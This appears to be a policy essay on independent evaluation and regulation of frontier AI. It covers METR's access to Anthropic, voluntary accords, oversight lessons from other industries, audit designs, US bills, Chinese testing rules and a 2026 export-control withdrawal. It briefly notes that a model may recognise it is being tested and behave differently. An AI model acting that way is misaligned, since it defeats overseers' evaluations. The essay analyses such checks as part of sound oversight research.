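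The arrangement leaves METR partly dependent on developers. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could buy tokens elsewhere, but it needs the developers to share confidential evidence. An evaluator that annoys a developer may therefore keep its funding but lose the ability to do its job.

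Critics think this makes the arrangement close to worthless. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to disqualify itself under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have dated or lived with.

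Personal ties evidently did not stop METR from openly criticizing Anthropic. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It expected Anthropic to change the public version in response. But the model was already on the market, and improving a report costs a company much less than delaying a product. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would treat an evaluator whose finding threatened a major launch.

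The criticism about staffing is harder to answer, because two and a half people can examine one well-defined question in eleven weeks but can't watch everything a large AI company does. They also depend on the company to answer honestly. After reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage in 2025, METR said it had assumed the company was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access should help, because evaluators can look for evidence the company did not think to offer or chose to withhold.

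Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees over their contacts with evaluators, whatever the facts behind it, may have made staff elsewhere more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

Anthropic has given up some of its control over what outside evaluators publish. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed its treatment of misalignment, the company had the right to veto the whole review. It did not use that right, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments, none of which altered their conclusions. They noted that Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under the new terms the company cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, although it can still require some redactions.

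Giving up the veto is a bigger concession than it looks, because a veto can make the overall picture wrong even if every published sentence is true. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews of Heron's developer, and five are critical. If the company blocks three of the critical ones, only two of the seven published reviews, or 29 percent, are critical. If the company can redact reviews but not block them, all ten appear. Readers may not be able to check the evaluator's reasons, but they will know how often it was critical.

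Anthropic also chooses its outside evaluators. Its criteria are sensible, but the company decides who meets them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models, including in how tests can go wrong. They should also be independent, which means they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Besides METR, Anthropic has chosen SecureBio and Accenture, and it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. SecureBio is a natural choice for biological risks because it helped create the virology test that Anthropic already uses. An evaluator that knows a test well can spot poor results more easily. But it may also be slow to notice flaws in its own test, so Anthropic would benefit from having someone else review the test.

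Accenture is a more surprising choice because it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models it will evaluate. The consulting company helps businesses and governments use AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation work, but separating the evaluators from the sales staff would not remove the parent company's interest. METR fits Anthropic's own standard of financial and operational independence much better.

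Accenture's advantage is its size. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. METR's recent fundraising is small by comparison. Giving every frontier developer a permanent team of outside evaluators would require training many more of them, and a large firm can probably do that faster than a nonprofit.

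Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should be allowed to see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, adds that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Developers could pay into a shared fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. Each company would then have less reason to pick a lenient one, and evaluators could publish bad results without worrying about being invited back.

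Amodei has promised that access will be ongoing, and compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is useful, but it makes the present arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank can't remove a supervisor after a disagreement, because the supervisor's authority comes from the state. Anthropic could end METR's access, and for now the evaluators are protected mainly by how bad that would look. For this reason, some proposals would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

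### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Governments have endorsed outside evaluation twice since September without requiring it. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards.

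The signatories promised to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the accord sets no deadline for admitting them and gives them no veto over a release. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are fair. All six companies have accepted the principle of outside evaluation, which is progress, particularly as some have been much less open than Anthropic, but each can decide for itself what the principle requires.

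The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and gave outside testers no power to block a release. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

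Shared alerts could be useful even without stronger testing rules, because companies may learn about problems in their own models from a failure at another company. But "where appropriate" leaves the most important choice to the developer, as similar wording did in Seoul two years earlier. A company could invite one friendly evaluator to examine one model after its release and still plausibly claim to have honoured both agreements.

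## Evidence from other industries

Companies in older industries have for decades tested their own products, hired their own inspectors and policed one another, and researchers have measured how well some of these arrangements worked. Five cases are especially useful because they divide the three powers differently.

| | Who sets the test | Who runs it | Who can stop the product or plant |
|---|---|---|---|
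| Pollution audits in Gujarat | The government | An auditor the plant hires | The state regulator |
| Responsible Care, US chemicals | The trade association, but each company picks its own targets | The company | Nobody, under the code |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The aviation regulator | Boeing, with some of its staff acting for the regulator | The aviation regulator |
| New drugs | The company, under the regulator's rules | The company | The drug regulator |
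| US nuclear plants | The industry's own institute, alongside the regulator | Staff from the institute and from other plants | The nuclear regulator |

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can decertify an auditor who files false reports, and a plant can't use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row.

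A plant could shop around for a lenient auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

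The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system, randomly putting about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. These plants could no longer choose their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees and was higher for auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat ones.

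Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

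The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from better incentives and not just better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because owners expected the regulator to act on honest reports mainly when pollution was far above the limit. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over.

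Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the plants might have started colluding with the auditors.

The finding about incentives should apply to AI, because evaluators such as METR depend on developers for access even if they take no fees. The link between honest reports and penalties should apply too, which is less encouraging because outside evaluators of AI models mostly report to companies and the public, who can't impose penalties.

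Repeat checks would be much harder to do for AI models. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods, so a large and consistent gap was good evidence of false reporting. But two honest teams can get very different scores from the same AI model if one is better at elicitation, as the tests of GPT-4 Turbo showed.

There are also far fewer models than factories. If an auditor covers 15 plants and each has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 96 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁵). For an evaluator that assesses two frontier models a year, the chance is 36 percent (1 − 0.8²). Someone would have to repeat most AI evaluations to deter careless or dishonest ones.

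### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In the 1980s, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989, the American industry's main trade association created a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

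The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but in the first decade or so it never did.

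King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked whether the code worked. They used emissions reports that plants had to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency to follow about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, since a large dye works will naturally emit more than a small soap factory.

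Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their sector, and they did not improve faster afterwards. In one of the study's models, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the code began, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that membership hid poor performance by making good and bad companies look alike to outsiders.

Some of their results suggest that members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The safer conclusion is that the code did not speed up members' progress on toxic emissions. It may have done more to prevent accidents, which is plausible because an explosion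 costs the company a lot of money, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

From 2005, the association required outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and reports no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. A likely reason is that certifiers mainly check a company's management system, so an auditor can confirm that the company has a procedure for reducing waste without finding out whether waste has fallen.

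The American Chemistry Council's recent figures are weak evidence that its Responsible Care code works, because they don't compare members with non-members. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. But the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half in the period that King and Lenox studied, when members were doing no better than non-members.

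This case is the most like AI safety frameworks of the five. In both, companies facing public alarm agreed to a common set of practices, chose their own targets and reported on themselves. The smokescreen problem probably applies to AI too, because a developer with a thin framework can truthfully say it has signed the Seoul commitments, just as one with a thorough framework can.

The same measurement cannot be made for AI developers. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law made both report the same emissions in the same way. AI developers use different tests, change them often and publish what they choose. Even with perfect data, a comparison of about a dozen companies would be much weaker than one of 1,500. The frameworks could be working as badly as Responsible Care did, or much better, and nobody could show statistically which was true.

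### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, but they represented the FAA when they checked whether a design met the agency's rules. The arrangement exists because the manufacturer has the engineers who know the product best, and the reason for letting AI developers test their own models is much the same.

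The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 with new flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. False readings from that sensor set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

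The FAA had the power to refuse certification but did not know enough about MCAS to use that power. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had given the FAA a huge amount of data without pointing out that the software was new. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said Boeing staff had agreed at a 2013 meeting never to talk about MCAS outside the company. According to CBS News, the likely motive was to avoid extra costs. If the FAA had treated MCAS as a new function, it might have required simulator training for pilots, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its Southwest Airlines contract alone.

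The employees who represented the FAA were supposed to prevent this. In 2016, one of them raised concerns within Boeing about the software but did not pass them on to the regulator, and Boeing did not change the design adequately, according to Business Jet Traveler. One concern was that MCAS could activate repeatedly, as it did on both flights.

Boeing was also under commercial pressure, and the House committee found that it had cut costs and protected its schedule to compete with a new Airbus model, as described in JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee also found that managers at the FAA, Boeing's regulator, had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

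The inspector general concluded in an audit that the delegation arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough. This supports the main criticism of delegation in the committee's report. Democratic staff wrote that report, so its language may be partly political.

The penalties for putting pressure on these employees were small. Boeing settled two cases that included such allegations for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, although a 2020 law allows larger penalties. After the crashes, the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation, according to DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021). A penalty of that size outweighs a saving of $400 million only if the company thinks it has more than a 16 percent chance of paying it. The long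 grounding of the aircraft cost Boeing much more, but executives won't expect that cost if they don't expect a crash.

The regulator's dependence on the company for information is the problem that carries over most clearly to AI. A government with the power to block a model could still approve a dangerous one because the developer had not told it which findings mattered. METR's reviews have the same weakness on a smaller scale.

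Aviation's problem with upgrades also applies to AI. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and DOT OIG found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft models. AI developers often release new versions of old models, as Google did with Deep Think, and someone has to know what has changed before deciding that a full test is unnecessary.

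Aviation regulators and manufacturers have had decades of flights and accident investigations to help them improve their standards, and DOT OIG describes the FAA's historical safety record as excellent. The MAX therefore shows how delegation can fail, but not that it usually does. A regulator that delegated AI testing would have no comparable record for judging whether the arrangement was working. And whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft, an AI regulator could not withdraw a model from use once its weights were public.

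### Drug trials

Drug companies run most of the trials used to decide whether they can sell their products, but few people would call this self-regulation, because regulators make the decision. In the United States, a company must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop a trial that looks too dangerous. The company and the FDA usually discuss the design of the main trials in advance, including what will count as success. After the trials, the company submits detailed data on individual patients. FDA staff can redo the analysis, inspect the sites where the trials took place and refuse approval.

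Manufacturers still visibly influence the evidence about their products. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, has combined many comparisons of manufacturer-sponsored and independent studies. The 2017 version of its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues), found that sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would.

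The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). The sponsors' influence must therefore lie partly in decisions these checks miss, such as which rival treatment to compare against, which results to emphasise and which studies to publish. Some of the difference may also be innocent, because companies prefer to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

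Antidepressant trials show how much it matters who sees all the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials with what medical journals had published about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of them. Of the 36 others, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51 percent positive.

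This is probably the most useful of the five cases for AI. It suggests that developers, who have the skill and access to run the tests, can keep running them if someone else approves the pass mark in advance, sees every result and decides whether to release the model. If Heron's developer had registered its novice study with a regulator, along with the 63 percent pass mark and one method of analysis, it could not have chosen among four defensible methods after seeing the data. It would also have had to report the tests it abandoned, including those that went badly.

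Drug regulation also suggests that industry money is a smaller problem than letting companies choose their reviewer. Companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's work on new drugs, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its fee to another agency. The central fund in Gujarat worked on the same principle.

An AI regulator could copy the FDA's procedure exactly and still have much weaker evidence than the FDA does. Drug trials often take years, but the drug stays the same throughout. A frontier model may have a successor within months, and its developer can change it after the tests with new training or better tools. Drug trials also measure the outcome that matters, in the kind of people who will take the drug, whereas tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons have to rely on substitutes. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested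 and behave differently.

### The nuclear industry's institute

The best-known success of self-regulation is probably the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It sends teams to inspect every nuclear plant in the country roughly every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other plants, who watch the operators and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. The institute then rates each plant and keeps the ratings from the public, but the chief executives of the other companies learn who is doing badly.

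A poor rating also costs a company money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The companies also have reason to care about one another's safety, hence the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*. By law, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the operators of all the other large reactors must contribute. Another serious accident could also have turned the public against every nuclear plant in the country.

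Rees considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point to several differences between it and Responsible Care. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could punish companies that shirked. By the time of their study, the institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

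The evidence for this success is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Every American nuclear operator joined the institute, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators would have learned from experience anyway. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

A few of these conditions exist in AI. The industry has only a handful of leading developers, and a disaster caused by one would probably lead to harsh laws for all of them. Peer inspection would also make good use of scarce skills, since most experts in elicitation work for rival developers.

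But rivalry is also the main obstacle to AI developers inspecting each other. Power companies mostly served separate regions at regulated prices, so a visiting engineer who learned a better way to run a reactor did not take customers from the host. An OpenAI researcher inspecting Anthropic would see methods that are very valuable to OpenAI. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show competitors the kind of evidence it redacted from METR's public report.

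Insurance would be difficult to copy too. Suppose an insurer covers the first $5 billion of damage from Heron. If the annual risk of a disaster at least that large is 1 percent, the insurer has to charge at least $50 million a year to break even. If better safeguards cut the risk to 0.2 percent, it could charge as little as $10 million, and the developer could save $40 million a year. But to set those prices, the insurer has to be able to tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.2 percent risk. Nuclear insurers can look at years of equipment failures and emergency shutdowns at similar plants. AI has no comparable record, and each new model may fail in ways that the previous one did not.

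AI developers also do not share liability for one another's accidents, whereas reactor operators do. Heron's developer would pay nothing towards a disaster caused by a competitor's model, so it has less reason to insist that the competitor test properly. The United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. The government used national security powers against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but a peer inspector could not count on it to do so again.

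## Mandatory external testing and audit

A law can treat outside testing and the power to stop a release separately. Illinois requires outside evaluation but lets only the developer stop a release. The European Commission can take a model off the market but doesn't test each one before release.

### Three designs

Under government testing, the developer of Heron, a new frontier model, tells an agency when it begins training the model and gives the agency access once the model is ready. Agency staff run dangerous-capability tests on a version that doesn't refuse requests, and separately try to break the safeguards. They then clear Heron, clear it for selected users only, or block it, and give their reasons in writing.

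The rule for a missed testing deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer can release the model if CAISI doesn't finish in time. If CAISI had too few staff, most models would be released untested under this rule, while treating a missed deadline as a refusal would keep safe models off the market. A sensible compromise is to allow one extension and then require a named official to decide based on the available evidence.

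Under licensed audit, a regulator writes a public standard and licenses private auditors to check companies against it. The regulator assigns an auditor to Heron's developer. The auditor reads the test records, interviews staff, repeats some of the tests and checks whether the company follows its own security rules. The company can correct factual errors before the auditor reports. A bad report doesn't stop a release by itself, so the law has to require a good report before release or let the regulator act on a bad one.

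Approved company testing is modelled on drug regulation. Before testing Heron, the developer sends an authority its plan, including the tasks, the pass mark, the amount of elicitation and the method of analysis. The authority approves the plan or demands changes. The developer then runs the tests and submits every result, including those from tests it abandoned, and the authority decides whether the developer can release the model.

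The table gives one workable version of each design. A legislature could vary nearly every entry.

| | Government testing | Licensed audit | Approved company testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Each new frontier model, and updates that make one much more capable | Every six months, and after serious incidents | Before the company starts its dangerous-capability tests |
| Access | The model with and without refusals, its reasoning and its safeguards | Documents, staff, test records and security systems | The plan and all results, with the right to watch or repeat any test |
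| Deadline | 30 days, with one extension | 60 days, and the finding expires after six months | 30 days for the plan and 30 for the results |
| Appeal | To an expert panel, then the courts | To the regulator, then the courts | To an expert panel, then the courts |
| Funding | Taxes or a fixed levy on developers | A levy from which the regulator pays auditors | Fixed fees that don't depend on the decision |
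| Internal deployment | Agency clears a model before most staff can use it | Auditor checks the rules for internal use and whether staff follow them | Plan includes tests the model must pass before wide internal use |

Government testers can use classified knowledge, while auditors are better able to find problems that no test of a single model would show, such as weak protection against theft. Approved company testing best uses the developer's skill at elicitation, but the authority needs staff who can recognise a weak testing plan. A law could combine these designs, for instance by having auditors check whether a company submitted all its results.

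### Levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a detailed version of private audit. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its internal models, security and decision-making. They would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AI Assurance Level 1, which the proposal equates with the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and is mostly limited to judging particular systems. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, depends less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

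Suppose Heron's developer claims that no employee used the model before its safety tests finished. A level 1 auditor might have to accept a written statement. At level 2, the auditor could interview engineers and read the access logs. At level 4, the auditor could also confirm that the logs were complete and that nobody had run a second copy elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These recommendations are realistic, but under them, audits in the next few years would catch careless companies more reliably than dishonest ones. Nobody could comply with a law that required level 4 today.

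Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they stopped being true. This rule suits AI because a developer can change a model within days of an audit. The proposal calls for several measures to keep auditors independent: disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Another body, like the one that oversees company accountants in the United States, would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The proposal leaves open who should pay, but recommends research into alternatives to payment by the audited company.

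It also relies largely on incentives such as government purchasing rules and insurance. Auditors would report to boards and sometimes to regulators, but would have no veto.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei had already proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards (Amodei). In his November essay he set out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

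1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block releases, and also internal training and deployment, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
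3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle allows either government testing or licensed audit. Its most important feature is the power over internal models, which a veto on release alone would not cover. Amodei also wants decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

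Anthropic would benefit from some of these rules because it already admits embedded evaluators and has started a short waiting period, while some competitors would have to catch up. But it would also be among the first companies to have a model blocked. The proposal is fairly credible because Anthropic has more experience of being blocked than anyone else and still wants the government to have the power to block models.

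### The bills in Congress

Earlier drafts in 2026 offered companies relief from state laws in return for federal oversight. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

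In July, Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which included independent audits and duties that depended on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another bill that month would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, though their draft would still have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

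*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were under consideration by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
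| Release | Commerce Secretary can block it | Needs approval in advance | Government can block dangerous models |
| Standards | Set by the government | Licensing regime for advanced models | No binding federal safety standards |
| Sponsors | Both parties | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan, a Democrat; Obernolte is not formally on it |

The SAFE AI Act is closest to government testing, and the other two are closer to licensed audit. None of them seems to follow the drug model. SAFE would cover models before internal deployment as well as before release. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of the work.

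Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the proposed AI safety legislation, argued that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors are still asking experts to comment on the text.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the tasks models can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, those tasks will be 6 to 23 times as long by then. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with a few risks for which CAISI already has tests.

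Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the chances of a bill. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. Supporters would then need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto, which seems very unlikely unless many more Republicans back the bill.

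Meanwhile, without a new law, the administration has put some pressure on companies. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### China's tests

China already requires testing, though mostly of the content models produce. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else, and it submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose officials can put their own questions to the model. The system therefore resembles company testing subject to official approval, with the state setting the pass mark.

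A technical document from 2024 sets out the test rules, and a national standard followed in 2025. Under the 2024 rules, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and must refuse no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

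The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state. It then covers discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The document also tells companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it includes no test for these dangers.

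A pass mark of 90 percent allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, but a single answer with working instructions for a weapon could be disastrous. The Measures also don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so the company could use a dangerous model internally without any assessment.

Other governments could still learn from two features. Companies know the pass mark in advance, and the limit on unnecessary refusals discourages them from passing by making the model useless. But a government can also use such a regime to suppress opinions it dislikes.

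### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The United States had no law for blocking AI models in June 2026, but it blocked Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. In a letter on 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barred foreign nationals from using the models without a licence. He did not explicitly demand a worldwide withdrawal, but Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it had little choice but to withdraw the models for everyone.

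The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that could reach foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that this was the first time the department had used its power over emerging technologies (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

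Lawyers doubted that the letter was valid, partly because people use Claude over the internet and never receive the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had consistently said that remote access to software was not an export. The rule on military intelligence also applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, concluded that the legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

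The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and described the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

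Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that other departments had not reviewed it and did not have to. Anthropic's evidence is more detailed than the government's, but Anthropic lost sales, so outsiders can't be sure how serious the danger was. According to a person close to Anthropic, the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it, which would mean that officials reversed themselves within days.

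On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days. Lutnick attributed the change to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

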